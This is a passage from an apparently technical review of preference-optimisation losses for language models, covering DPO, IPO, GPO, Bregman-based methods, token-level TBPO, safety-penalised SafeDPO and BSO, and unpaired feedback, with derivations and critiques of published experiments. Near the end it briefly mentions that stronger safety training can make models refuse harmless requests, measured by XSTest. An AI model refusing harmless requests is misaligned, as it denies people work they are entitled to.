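For the logarithmic loss, φ(p) = p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), and the excess is the KL divergence between the true and predicted probabilities. In the table, forecasting 90% instead of 80% raises the expected loss by 0.545 − 0.500 ≈ 0.044, which is this KL divergence. For the squared loss, the excess is (p − q)², or 0.01 for the same forecasts.

### The condition on a margin loss

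A policy produces a margin u, so a preference loss needs a way to convert margins into probabilities. DPO uses q = σ(u) and then applies the logarithmic loss. Reid and Williamson call the function that maps probabilities to scores the link, and a proper loss combined with a link a proper composite loss. They prove that a differentiable margin loss ℓ(u) can be proper under only one conversion:

q = ℓ′(−u) / ( ℓ′(−u) + ℓ′(u) ).

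A loss with DPO's optimum must have σ(u) on the right-hand side. Setting the two equal gives

ℓ′(−u) = e^u ℓ′(u).

The same condition follows directly from the annotators' votes. If a share p of annotators prefers y_w, the average loss is p ℓ(u) + (1 − p) ℓ(−u). For every p, the slope of this average must be zero when u equals the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)).

Multiplying both sides of the condition by e^(−u/2) shows that e^(u/2) ℓ′(u) has the same value at u and −u. The condition therefore amounts to

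ℓ′(u) = −e^(−u/2) g(u), with g even, meaning that g(−u) = g(u).

The slope of the average loss is then e^(−u/2) g(u) [ (1 − p)e^u − p ]. If g is positive, the loss falls until u reaches the log-odds and rises afterwards, so its only minimum is at the log-odds.

The table gives g for several losses, using cosh(z) = (e^z + e^(−z))/2. The SBA row uses the scale s = 4.

| Loss | ℓ(u) | g(u) |
|---|---|---|
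| DPO | log(1 + e^(−u)) | 1 / (2 cosh(u/2)) |
| SBA | e^(−(1+λ)u)/(4(1 + λ)) − e^(λu)/(4λ) | ½ cosh((λ + ½)u) |
| Exponential (SBA, λ = −½) | e^(−u/2) | ½ |
| KLIEP | e^(−u) − u | 2 cosh(u/2) |
| Savage | 1/(1 + e^u)² | 1 / (4 cosh³(u/2)) |

Substituting q = σ(u) into the squared loss from forecasting gives the Savage loss, since 1 − σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^u). The same substitution in any strictly proper loss that treats the two outcomes alike gives another member of the family.

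### Recovering a generator from a loss

The weight that a BPO loss gives a pair is W(R) = R²h″(R) + h″(1/R)/R, where R = e^(−u) and W(R) = −ℓ′(u). In terms of R, the condition on ℓ′ becomes W(1/R) = W(R)/R. Given any positive, continuous W with this property, define a generator by

h″(R) = W(R) / (2R²).

The first term of the BPO weight is then W(R)/2. The second is R W(1/R)/2, which also equals W(R)/2, so they sum to W(R). Since h″ is positive, integrating it twice gives a strictly convex generator. For DPO, this recovers the logistic generator.

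A single loss can have several generators. KLIEP's generator, R log R − R, has h″(R) = 1/R, while −log R has h″(R) = 1/R². Both give W(R) = 1 + R, and so the same loss up to a constant, but their divergences differ on individual comparisons. When an 80% majority favours one response, the data ratio is 0.25 in four-fifths of the recorded comparisons and 4 in the rest. At a model ratio of 1, the divergences for these two data ratios are 0.40 and 2.55 with the first generator, and 0.64 and 1.61 with the second. Averaged over all the comparisons, both generators give 0.83.

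The generator can also be computed from the forecasting loss. *Binary Losses for Density Ratio Estimation* (2024) characterises the classification losses that estimate a density ratio, which equals q/(1 − q) when a classifier outputs the probability q. BPO's ratio gives the odds that the dispreferred response wins, so q = 1/(1 + R). The corresponding generator is

h(R) = (1 + R) φ( 1/(1 + R) ).

For the logarithmic loss, h(R) = R log R − (1 + R) log(1 + R). This is twice the generator that BPO uses for DPO, because BPO counts each comparison twice. With this h, p B_h(R_data, R_θ) equals B_φ(p, q), where p is the share of comparisons in which y_w wins.

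### Losses with other optima

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses a squared loss, and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) uses a hinge loss, which is zero once the margin reaches a threshold. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) writes both as functions of u and lists several other classification losses that could serve as preference losses. The table gives the margin that minimises the average loss on a single pair for majorities of different sizes.

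| Loss | 60% | 80% | 99% | Unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, Savage and all BPO losses | 0.41 | 1.39 | 4.60 | Infinite |
| Exponential, e^(−u) | 0.20 | 0.69 | 2.30 | Infinite |
| IPO, (u − 1)² | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 1 |
| Truncated quadratic, max(0, 1 − u)² | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 1 or more |
| SLiC, max(0, 1 − u) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 or more |

The exponential loss e^(−u) is minimised when u is half the log-odds. This only rescales β, because the exponential loss at β has the same optimum as DPO at 2β.

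The squared loss is lowest at u = 2p − 1, so u corresponds to a probability of (1 + u)/2 instead of σ(u). *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses* (2012) lists the squared loss among the proper composite losses, alongside the logistic and exponential losses. IPO's loss can therefore estimate annotators' probabilities, but the same probabilities lead to a different policy than under DPO.

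Minimising the hinge loss identifies only which response the majority prefers. The minimiser is the same for a 51% majority as for a 99% majority, so no link can recover the probability from it. *Surrogate regret bounds for generalized classification performance metrics* (2015) notes that the hinge loss is not a proper composite loss.

### What IPO gains

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) introduced IPO because DPO still assumes that a reward for each response can replace pairwise preferences. IPO scores a response by its average probability of beating the other responses in the data. Suppose again that annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and A to C, each 80% of the time, which the Bradley–Terry model cannot reproduce. If the data cover all pairs equally and a response paired with itself counts as a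 tie, the average win probabilities are 0.7 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.3 for C. The optimal IPO margin between two responses is twice the difference between their averages, so it is 0.8 between A and C and 0.4 for the other pairs. The policy is still a compromise between the three comparisons, but the quantity it optimises is well defined without the Bradley–Terry model.

IPO also continues to penalise movement away from the reference model when annotators are unanimous. Tang and colleagues show this with an example from the IPO paper, where y₁ always beats y₂ and y₃, and y₂ always beats y₃. The reference model gives each response a probability of one third. DPO drives the probability of y₁ towards 1 whatever the value of β. With β = 1, IPO's optimum gives the three responses probabilities of about 0.56, 0.29 and 0.15. With β = 0.1, it gives y₁ a probability of 0.999, so the penalty limits the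 policy's movement only if β is large enough.

A finite target also helps when a pair has only one vote, since a single vote is always unanimous. IPO raises the pair's margin to 1 and lowers it if it goes further, whereas DPO keeps increasing it. But IPO's target is the same whether nearly everyone would agree with the vote or only a small majority would.

IPO's target is also relative to the reference model. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that even zero IPO loss can therefore leave the dispreferred response more likely. With β = 0.1, a margin of 1 raises the log-ratio of the preferred response to the dispreferred one by 10. If that log-ratio is −12 under the reference model, it is still −2 after training. DPO's optimum can have the same problem whenever the preference is not unanimous.

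### Generalized Preference Optimization

Tang and colleagues define Generalized Preference Optimization (GPO) as a family of losses f(u), where f is convex and has a negative slope at zero. The negative slope ensures that the optimal margin on a single pair has the right sign, but it does not fix the margin's size. Tang and colleagues prove that the policy minimising f(u) is the optimal KL-regularised policy for the reward function that minimises the same f applied to reward differences. DPO, IPO and SLiC therefore all optimise a reward under a KL penalty, but they infer different rewards from the same votes.

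GPO and BPO overlap, but neither contains the other. IPO belongs only to GPO, and SBA with a positive λ belongs only to BPO because its loss is not convex.

For small margins, a smooth f behaves like IPO's squared loss with β multiplied by |f″(0)/f′(0)|. This factor is 1 for IPO and ½ for DPO, so DPO needs a β twice as large to restrain the policy equally near the reference model. The factor is also ½ for every other smooth loss that shares DPO's optimum, because g is even and therefore has zero slope at zero. All these losses therefore agree to second order in u once they are rescaled to have the same gradient at u = 0, and the choice between them matters only when margins are well away from zero.

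The second-order part of the loss penalises squared margins, which keeps the policy near the reference model on pairs from the dataset. Tang and colleagues show that the gradient of the KL penalty has the same form, but with pairs sampled from the current policy. In their summarisation runs, the squared-margin penalty and the KL divergence moved together while the policy was near the reference model, but less closely as it moved away.

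### A choice model with abstention

Zhou and colleagues use one proper loss, whose excess loss is the Bregman penalty for moving away from the reference model, and another to compare predicted choices with the annotators' votes. DPO uses the logarithmic loss in both roles. ORPO also uses it for the votes but uses a different proper loss for the penalty.

Between the two losses, Zhou and colleagues place a choice model that is more general than Bradley–Terry:

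P(y beats y′) = F( r(y) − r(y′) ), with F increasing and F(z) + F(−z) ≤ 1.

The annotator declines to choose with probability 1 − F(z) − F(−z), where z is the difference between the two responses' rewards. For example, if F(z) = σ(z − 1) and the rewards are equal, each response wins 27% of the time and the annotator abstains 46% of the time. If the rewards differ by 2, the better response wins 73% of the time, the worse one wins 5%, and the annotator abstains 22% of the time.

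The model follows from assumptions about how annotators' choices relate to one another. The main one, monotonicity, is that if annotators prefer A to B at least as strongly as D to E, and B to C at least as strongly as E to F, then they prefer A to C at least as strongly as D to F. The proof also lets annotators choose between lotteries, each of which yields one of two responses at random. The model gives each response a single score, so, like Bradley–Terry, it cannot represent a cycle of majority preferences.

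Zhou and colleagues use this model to justify SimPO's target margin γ, because F(z) = σ(z − γ) satisfies the condition for any nonnegative γ. However, ordinary preference datasets contain only completed choices. In the example with γ = 1 and a reward difference of 2, the better response wins 94% of the completed choices. Fitting SimPO's loss to those choices alone gives a margin of about 3.7 instead of 2.

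### Any loss with any choice model

Zhou and colleagues' main theorem covers any pair of a strictly decreasing margin loss and a strictly increasing choice function F. For each pair, they construct a proper loss that contains the margin loss as one of its two parts. They conclude that designers of preference methods can ignore the choice model, because a suitable proper loss always exists.

This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because a proper loss has one part for each outcome and the designer can choose only one of them under the theorem. For the exponential loss e^(−u) and the Bradley–Terry model, properness requires a loss of e^(−u) when the first response wins and u when it loses. The average, p e^(−u) + (1 − p)u, is lowest at the log-odds. But training on preference pairs applies the exponential loss to the winner's margin over the loser in every pair, so the loss is e^u instead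 of u when the first response loses. If the first response wins 80% of the time, the average loss is then lowest when the policy's margin is 0.69, which corresponds to a probability of 67% under the Bradley–Terry model.

Reid and Williamson's result explains the discrepancy, since a margin loss applied to both outcomes is consistent with only one link. The exponential loss can be fixed by including the missing part, so that each comparison counts once as a win at u and once as a loss at −u. The total is then e^(−u) − u, which is BPO's KLIEP loss.

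Zhou and colleagues' theorem also requires the loss to keep falling as the margin grows, which excludes IPO's squared loss. In their table of methods, they instead represent IPO by a variant that is flat above the target margin and linear below zero.

### Non-convex losses

The theorem does not require the loss to be convex. Convexity in u means that a pair's weight never increases as its margin grows. Many classification methods use convex losses because they make optimisation easier, particularly when the score is linear in the parameters. A language model's margin is not linear in its parameters, so a convex loss does not make training a convex problem.

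A loss that shares DPO's optimum is convex only if |g′(u)| ≤ ½ g(u) at every u, so g can grow no faster than e^(|u|/2) and shrink no faster than e^(−|u|/2). At large margins, g approaches the shrinking limit for DPO and the growth limit for KLIEP. SBA is convex for λ between −1 and 0 but not for positive λ. With λ = 1.2, the setting that gave the best dialogue result, the weight starts to rise once the margin passes 0.18.

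The Savage loss, by contrast, is non-convex at margins below −0.69. Its weight is 0.25 at the start of training, peaks at 0.30 when the margin is −0.69, and falls to 0.09 at −3. It therefore gives little weight to votes that strongly contradict the policy, unlike SBA with a positive λ. Tang and colleagues note that this loss has proved robust to outliers in classification.

Zhou and colleagues tested a non-convex loss that equals e^(−u) for margins u above log(2/a) and a − (a²/4)e^u below. The loss levels off at a as the margin falls, which limits the influence of badly misranked pairs. They trained Gemma 2 2B for 200 steps with eight pairs per step, and another language model compared its responses with those of a model trained on the ordinary exponential loss. Averaged over two runs, the model trained on the non-convex loss won 44.6% of comparisons with a = 10, 54.5% with a = 6 and 53.0%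 with a = 3.

A larger a brings the loss closer to the exponential loss, so the result for a = 10 should be near 50%, but this setting had the largest gap. That suggests much of the variation is noise. The experiment did not include DPO, and Zhou and colleagues do not draw firm conclusions from it.

These losses also fail to estimate strong preferences. For small majorities they have the same optimum as e^(−u), but once the odds exceed a²/4, the average loss keeps falling as the margin grows. With a = 3, this happens for any majority above 69%. The loss is one part of a proper loss for every choice model in the theorem, but training on it cannot distinguish a 75% majority from a 95% majority.

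### Properness and win rates

Tang and colleagues compared the DPO, IPO, SLiC, exponential, truncated quadratic and Savage losses on summarisation. They used an 11-billion-parameter preference model both to relabel the dataset and to judge the results, so the preferences used in training and evaluation came from the same source. They trained small T5 language models with each loss at many values of β and evaluated them every 2,000 steps.

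All six losses reached a similar peak win rate at a similar KL divergence from the reference model. Training beyond that point lowered the win rate. The squared and truncated quadratic losses did best with β near 1, and most of the others with β near 10. A second experiment used the original human labels and another language model as judge. The losses again performed similarly, and the choice of β mattered more than the choice of loss.

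The SLiC loss performed about as well as the others even though it cannot estimate annotators' preference probabilities. A proper loss guarantees accurate probabilities only with unlimited votes and a sufficiently flexible model. A win rate compares individual responses, so a policy can score well by making good responses likely even if its margins misstate how many annotators would agree.

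## Ratio matching for single tokens and for safety labels

The BPO loss that Kim and colleagues derived requires only that the model ratio become its reciprocal when the winner and loser are swapped, so researchers can change what the ratio contains and keep the loss. *TokenRatio* (ICML 2026) presents Token-level Bregman Preference Optimization (TBPO), which uses a separate ratio for each pair of tokens. *BSO* presents Bregman Safety Optimization, which adds labels that mark responses as safe or unsafe.

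### Scoring a single token

A language model chooses each token based on the prefix, which is the prompt and the tokens written so far. TBPO scores these choices with quantities from reinforcement learning. Q(s, z) is the expected reward if the model writes token z after prefix s and the reference model then finishes the response. V(s) is the average of Q(s, z) over the tokens the reference model might write. The advantage, A(s, z) = Q(s, z) − V(s), measures how much better z is than that average.

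Suppose the right answer to a question is "Yes", and the reference model opens with "Yes" or "No" equally often. Responses that open with "Yes" have a reward of 2 and those that open with "No" have a reward of 0, whatever follows. Then V is 1 before the first token, so "Yes" has an advantage of 1 and "No" has an advantage of −1. Every later token has an advantage of 0.

An earlier method, TDPO, applies the KL-regularised objective separately at every prefix. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced it. At each prefix the policy should maximise its expected advantage minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model's next-token distribution. The solution has the familiar form:

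π*(z|s) = π_ref(z|s) exp(Q(s, z)/β) / Z(s).

This policy generally differs from DPO's optimum, because Q assumes that the untrained reference model will write the rest of the response. Suppose one opening leads to a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability under the reference model, and another always leads to 1. Both have Q = 1, so if the reference model uses them equally often, the token-level optimum does too. With β = 0.1, DPO's optimum chooses the first opening more than 99.9% of the time, because the trained policy can follow it with the continuation that earns 2. Expected reward is about 2 under DPO's optimum and 1.5 under the token-level one.

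TDPO still applies the Bradley–Terry model to whole responses. Solving the formula for the advantage gives

A(s, z) = β log( π*(z|s) / π_ref(z|s) ) + β KL(π_ref‖π*), with the KL divergence taken over next tokens after s.

Summing the advantages in each response gives DPO's margin plus β times the difference between two sums of KL divergences, one along y_w and one along y_l. Another setting adjusts the influence of these KL terms. The practical effect may be small. *TGDPO* (2025), which uses token-level rewards to guide DPO, found TDPO's results very close to DPO's on three benchmarks of open-ended answers.

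### Comparing tokens after different prefixes

TBPO moves the Bradley–Terry model itself to single tokens. At position t, it compares the next token of y_w after prefix s_w with the next token of y_l after prefix s_l:

P(winner's token beats loser's token) = σ( S(s_w, y_w,t) − S(s_l, y_l,t) ).

The score S can be either Q or A. Let u_t be the token margin, β times the difference between the two tokens' log-ratios of policy to reference. With S = Q, the optimum formula gives

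Q(s_w, y_w,t) − Q(s_l, y_l,t) = u_t + β log Z(s_w) − β log Z(s_l).

In DPO both responses follow the same prompt, so the partition functions cancel. Here they cancel only at the first token. After that the prefixes usually differ, and a correction w_t remains in the model ratio:

R_t = exp(−u_t) w_t^β, with w_t = Z(s_l)/Z(s_w).

*CHiP* (2025), which adapts token-level preference optimisation to models that process more than text, points out the same failure to cancel.

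If the winner's prefix is already more promising, w_t is below 1. The prefix then accounts for part of the preference, so the next token has less to account for. The TBPO-Q variant estimates log Z with a small network attached to the language model's last hidden layer. This network has its own optimiser, and its gradients do not change the language model.

The TBPO-A variant uses advantages instead. Subtracting V removes the partition function but leaves

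w_t = exp( KL_l − KL_w ),

where KL_l and KL_w are the divergences KL(π_ref‖π*) over next tokens after the two prefixes. TBPO-A replaces the unknown π* with the current policy. It then estimates each divergence from a token drawn from the reference model, as r − 1 − log r, where r is the policy's probability for that token divided by the reference model's. TDPO's code takes the complete next-token distributions as input, so it can compute the same divergence without sampling.

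Both variants minimise the average BPO loss over positions:

(1/T) Σ_t [ h′(R_t)R_t − h(R_t) − h′(1/R_t) ],

where T is the length of the shorter response. The rest of the longer response, including the marker that ends it, contributes nothing. The experiments use SBA with λ = 0 and s = 4, so every position starts with DPO's weight of 0.5 when w_t = 1. TBPO-A's first update is therefore DPO's update on the first T tokens of each response, divided by T. Afterwards each position has its own weight, which never falls below 0.25 however well the policy fits that token pair.

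### Does the winner win at every position?

Annotators judge whole responses, but the loss applies their judgement at every token position. *TokenRatio* connects the two levels by expressing the probability that the first t tokens of y_w beat the first t tokens of y_l as the product of the t token-level win probabilities.

This rule cannot describe a forced choice between two responses. If the winner's token has an 80% chance at each of two positions, the products are 64% for y_w and 4% for y_l, which leaves 32% unassigned. Over 100 positions, even a 99% chance at each gives y_w only 37%. If both responses open with the same ten tokens, each of those comparisons is a 50% tie, so the product falls below 0.1% before the responses differ.

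The rule also hides a problem in the derivation of the loss. BPO obtains its second sample by reversing recorded comparisons. TBPO's proof does this at position t but still averages over prefix pairs ordered by the original outcome, even though reversing the comparison makes the other prefix the winner. The step is therefore exact at the first position, but at later positions it generally requires the two prefixes to have been equally likely to win.

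At position t, the loss fits the odds that the whole response wins, given both responses up to and including that token. In the "Yes" and "No" example, responses that open with "Yes" win 88% of comparisons. The second tokens don't affect the reward, so the response containing "Yes" still wins 88% of the time, whatever they are.

With β = 1, TBPO-Q can handle this correctly. Every second token has Q = 2 after "Yes" and Q = 0 after "No", so w_t is e^(−2). This matches the recorded odds when u_t = 0, so fitting the labels does not require changing the wording. Under TBPO-A, both second tokens have an advantage of 0, so the correct w_t is 1. The model therefore predicts a tie, but fitting the labels moves u_t towards 2.

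The policy cannot raise the probability of every possible second token after "Yes", because these probabilities must sum to one. Over many samples from the reference model, the updates to these probabilities initially cancel. They do not cancel if the dataset contains only one response with each prefix, so TBPO-A can reward wording that merely happened to follow a good opening.

The two variants estimate different corrections in this example, although *TokenRatio* says their scores are similar because they estimate the same one. TBPO-Q is also only approximate when later tokens matter. If the eventual reward difference is equally likely to be 0 or 4, its average of 2 implies an 88% win rate, but the actual rate is 74%.

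The optimality theorem requires sufficient model capacity and data that cover every combination of prefixes and tokens. Under these conditions, a policy that matches all the token-level odds equals π*. The published proof multiplies ratios over positions, but the result also follows without the multiplication rule. As in BPO's proof, the ratios of all possible winning tokens to one losing token determine the probabilities. The theorem therefore holds for token-level odds, but the recorded labels supply whole-response odds.

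Position matching also adds noise. An extra "Sure" at the start of one response shifts every later comparison by a token. A calculation that is correct until its last line can also lose, which puts all its correct steps on the losing side. *TokenRatio* presents the correction w_t as a safeguard against attributing a difference between whole responses to one token. It describes the method as a surrogate that does not assume better local choices are always sufficient.

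*Se-DPO* (2026) instead handles unequal tokens by varying the KL penalty across positions. A token with a smaller penalty gets more credit and more freedom to change.

### Scores and diversity with TBPO

The researchers trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and Llama 3 8B on a version labelled by a reward model. Both models had already been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Training lasted one epoch with β = 0.1. The table shows accuracy on ARC and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with standard errors. The averages also include four tests of commonsense, knowledge and truthfulness.

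| Model and method | ARC | GSM8K | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, DPO | 59.40 ± 1.43 | 34.87 ± 1.21 | 59.30 |
| Mistral 7B, TDPO | 61.54 ± 1.41 | 28.65 ± 1.24 | 58.41 |
| Mistral 7B, BPO | 57.67 ± 1.44 | 32.90 ± 1.29 | 58.29 |
| Mistral 7B, TBPO-Q | 59.74 ± 1.41 | 39.34 ± 1.34 | 60.95 |
| Mistral 7B, TBPO-A | 59.47 ± 1.43 | 39.04 ± 1.35 | 60.73 |
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 56.05 ± 1.45 | 74.20 ± 1.37 | 66.24 |
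| Llama 3 8B, TDPO | 59.04 ± 1.43 | 75.10 ± 1.36 | 67.91 |
| Llama 3 8B, BPO | 54.95 ± 1.45 | 73.22 ± 1.37 | 65.72 |
| Llama 3 8B, TBPO-Q | 64.07 ± 1.40 | 78.92 ± 1.12 | 70.38 |
| Llama 3 8B, TBPO-A | 64.08 ± 1.40 | 79.22 ± 1.21 | 70.50 |

If the errors on the six tests are independent, each average has a standard error of about 0.45 points. TBPO beats DPO by more than that on both models, though nearly half of the gain on Mistral comes from GSM8K. The standard errors account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs. BPO, which the researchers reimplemented, scored below DPO on both models, so a Bregman loss on whole responses did not produce the gain by itself. The experiments did not combine TBPO with the logistic generator, which would have isolated the effect of moving to tokens.

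Fixing w_t at 1 lowered Llama's average to 68.37, so roughly half of the improvement over DPO came from the correction. That share is surprisingly large for TBPO-A, because with β = 0.1, a difference of 1 between the KL divergences at two prefixes changes R_t by only about 10%. Reversing 10% of the training labels lowered the averages to 67.47 for TBPO-Q and 67.63 for TBPO-A. Both still exceed DPO's score when trained on clean labels, but the other methods were not trained on reversed labels, so the test does not show which method tolerates noise best.

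For dialogue, the language model DeepSeek-V3 compared Llama's answers with the preferred responses in 200 examples from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The win rates were 96.0% for TBPO-A, 95.5% for TBPO-Q, 90.5% for TDPO and 87.5% for DPO. The SFT model already won 86.5%, so the preferred responses are easy to beat.

Direct comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, are more informative. Two language-model judges gave TBPO-Q win rates of 73% and 77% against DPO, and 66% and 68% against TDPO. The judges agreed in 71% of individual comparisons.

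*TokenRatio* measures diversity using five sampled responses to each of 100 prompts. TBPO had higher entropy than DPO and TDPO, less overlap between responses, and a larger share of distinct words within the text. The paper plots these results without a table of values. The share of distinct words tends to fall as text gets longer, because common words recur. TBPO wrote shorter responses than its competitors in the dialogue and summarisation tests, so length may explain some of its gain in distinct words, and entropy and overlap are better evidence of variety.

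Training on four H100 processors took 1 hour 52 minutes with DPO, 2 hours 29 minutes with TDPO, 2 hours 52 minutes with TBPO-Q and 2 hours 38 minutes with TBPO-A.

### A reward with a safety penalty

Annotators sometimes find a harmful answer more helpful than a refusal. Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, handles this conflict by training a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm. Reinforcement learning then maximises reward while keeping the average cost below a limit, with a multiplier that adjusts the weight on cost during training. A limit on the average can still allow serious failures. For example, if 90% of responses have a cost of −1 and 10% have a cost of 5, the average is −0.4, which satisfies a limit of zero.

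*BSO* instead starts from preference pairs with a safety label for each response, s = 1 if it is unsafe and s = 0 if it is safe. The reward becomes r(x,y) − C s(x,y), where C is the penalty for an unsafe response. The KL optimum for this reward is proportional to

π_ref(y|x) exp( (r(x,y) − C s(x,y))/β ).

Take the ratio for y_w and y_l, so that the partition function cancels, and then take logarithms and multiply by β. The optimal margin is

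u = r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) − C(s_w − s_l).

The preference labels concern helpfulness alone, so under the Bradley–Terry model the data ratio is exp(−(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l))). Solving the previous equation for the reward difference gives the model ratio that should match it:

R_θ = exp(−u) exp(−C(s_w − s_l)).

Exchanging the responses changes the signs of both exponents and inverts the ratio, as BPO requires. The logistic generator then gives

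−log σ( u + C(s_w − s_l) ).

The table checks the sign for each kind of pair, writing d for the helpfulness difference r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l).

| Preferred response | Dispreferred response | Logistic loss | Optimal margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | −log σ(u) | d |
| Safe | Unsafe | −log σ(u − C) | d + C |
| Unsafe | Safe | −log σ(u + C) | d − C |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | −log σ(u) | d |

Subtracting C when the winner is safe and the loser is unsafe means the policy needs a larger margin in favour of the safe response to reach the same loss. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), developed independently of the BPO team, uses the same signs. It subtracts (s_l − s_w)Δ from the margin, which is the same term with Δ in place of C.

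Suppose the most helpful of the three responses in the earlier example is unsafe and the other two are safe. With β = 1 and no penalty, the unsafe response's optimal probability is 0.53. A penalty of C = 3 lowers this to 0.05. The unsafe response still wins 73% of helpfulness comparisons against the next best response, but its optimal margin over that response is 1 − 3 = −2.

### Swapping and dropping pairs

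Kim, Kim and colleagues impose a hard constraint that every unsafe response must have zero probability. They represent it by setting the reward of those responses to minus infinity. Their proof assumes that the reference model gives safe responses some minimum total probability for every prompt, since otherwise the constraint might leave the policy with almost no responses to generate.

An infinite penalty makes the right preference for some pairs obvious without any reward model. SafeDPO therefore changes the dataset before training:

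- if the preferred response is safe, the pair stays as it is;
- if the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, the two responses swap places;
- if both responses are unsafe, the pair is dropped.

*BSO* makes the same changes. Its formula could handle the original pairs directly, but a large C causes numerical problems. At the start of training, R_θ is e^(−C) for a pair with an unsafe winner and a safe loser, and e^C for the reverse. With C = 30 and the logistic generator, a pair with an unsafe winner has a weight of about 10⁻¹³. Swapping the winner and loser replaces this near-zero signal with a clear preference for the safe response.

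The swap also changes which policy the loss estimates. In the example with C = 3, the original votes and the safety term together give a finite optimal margin. After swapping, the safe response wins every recorded comparison with the unsafe one, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. The optimum is the policy with an infinite penalty, whatever the value of C in the formula.

This is consistent with SafeDPO, whose proof shows that Δ changes the path of training but not the optimum. But it means that *BSO*'s optimality theorem for a finite C does not describe the dataset *BSO* trains on. *BSO* presents its derivation as the justification that SafeDPO's margin lacked. The derivation produces that margin on the original pairs, but after the swap the label and the margin both reflect the safety difference.

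Dropping pairs also removes a prompt from training if its only recorded pair contains two unsafe responses, even though the model may need correction most on that prompt. Training on the remaining pairs can lower the probability of similar unsafe text through shared parameters, but no term in the loss acts directly on those two responses.

### How large is a moderate penalty?

*BSO* recommends a moderate C after the swap and uses C = 30 with SBA and λ = 0.2. A C of 30 is still very large under SBA. The table gives the starting weight of a pair with a safe winner and an unsafe loser. Pairs with matching safety labels always start at 0.5.

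| Penalty C | Logistic (SafeDPO) | SBA, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.99 | 101 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 41,000 |
| 30 | 1.00 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| 40 | 1.00 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ |

The logistic loss can at most double the weight of a mixed pair. Under SBA with C = 30, one mixed pair initially outweighs any realistic number of helpfulness-only pairs. *BSO* clips the overall gradient norm to 10, which keeps the update finite but preserves the imbalance within a batch. Helpfulness-only pairs therefore matter mainly in batches without a mixed pair, or once the margins of mixed pairs approach C.

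The researchers varied C from 5 to 50 on the smaller model, with λ fixed at 0.2. Low values left the model helpful but not much safer, C = 30 gave the best balance, and results worsened from C = 40 upward. *BSO* attributes both this decline and the earlier collapse at λ = 0.6 and C = 30 to the safety signal overwhelming helpfulness.

Both failures have the same starting weight, 1.8 × 10²⁰, because C(1 + λ) is 48 in each case. Computing the length of a gradient involves squaring its entries, and the square of this weight exceeds the largest number that standard 32-bit arithmetic can hold. At λ = 0.5, where training still worked, C(1 + λ) is 45 and the square of the weight is within the limit. The gradient also depends on other factors, so this does not prove that overflow caused the failures, but overflow is a simpler explanation than a sudden change in the balance between safety and helpfulness.

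### Experiments on PKU-SafeRLHF

*BSO* trained Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 3B on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a dataset of about 27,000 training pairs and 3,000 test entries with helpfulness preferences and binary safety labels. It compared its method with SFT, SafeDPO, Safe RLHF (which uses separate reward and cost models) and SACPO (which trains for helpfulness first and safety second).

Each trained model generated one response per test prompt. An existing reward model scored helpfulness, and an existing cost model classified a response as harmless if its cost was zero or less. BSO did best on both measures for Llama and Qwen, with a larger lead on Qwen. On Llama, a second evaluation with DeepSeek-V4 as judge also ranked BSO first for helpfulness and safety.

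*BSO* shows these scores only in figures, without a table or numerical margins of error. For Qwen, it describes the harmlessness advantage over SafeDPO at C = 30 as slight. *BSO* also appears to select C and λ on the test prompts used for the final comparison, which would favour its own method. A run took about 20 minutes for Qwen and 45 minutes for Llama on one H200 processor.

SafeDPO's own experiments tested models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on the same dataset. They also included Safe RLHF and a version of DPO trained only on pairs whose preferred response was safe. Kim, Kim and colleagues report much better safety with competitive helpfulness for SafeDPO, and conclude that removing pairs with unsafe preferred responses is not enough unless the model is also trained against unsafe responses.

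They also tested their models on XSTest, a benchmark that checks whether a model refuses harmless requests. *BSO* warns that stronger safety training can cause such refusals but does not test for them.

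## Learning from unpaired good and bad responses

*BSO* labels single responses as safe or unsafe but still trains on pairs. Much feedback contains no pairs, as when a user approves or rejects an answer without seeing an alternative. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *KTO* that such feedback is cheaper, faster to collect and more abundant than preference pairs.

Let p⁺ be the distribution of responses labelled good for a given prompt, and p⁻ the distribution of those labelled bad. Suppose the reference model writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, as before, and annotators label them good 20%, 70% and 95% of the time. Half of all responses are then labelled good.

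| Response | Reference | Labelled good | p⁺ | p⁻ | p⁻/p⁺ | p⁺/p⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 20% | 0.20 | 0.80 | 4 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.3 | 70% | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 2.33 |
| C | 0.2 | 95% | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 19 |

### Direct density ratio optimisation

DDRO, the method from Higuchi and Suzuki, trains the policy to match p⁺. It assumes that the reference model is a mixture of the two distributions,

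π_ref = α p⁺ + (1 − α) p⁻,

where α is the share of good responses and is the same for every prompt. This holds in the example with α = 0.5, because annotators labelled the reference model's own responses.

If the policy equalled p⁺, the mixture formula would give the distribution of bad responses as

q_θ = (π_ref − α π_θ) / (1 − α).

DDRO therefore models the true ratio p⁻/p⁺ as g_θ = q_θ/π_θ. At the start of training, g_θ is 1 for every response, and it should move to 4, 0.43 and 0.05.

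The loss is the Bregman divergence between the true ratio and g_θ, averaged over good responses. Higuchi and Suzuki use the logistic generator, and the unknown ratio drops out as in other density-ratio estimation. With E₊ as the average over good responses and E₋ as the average over bad ones, this leaves

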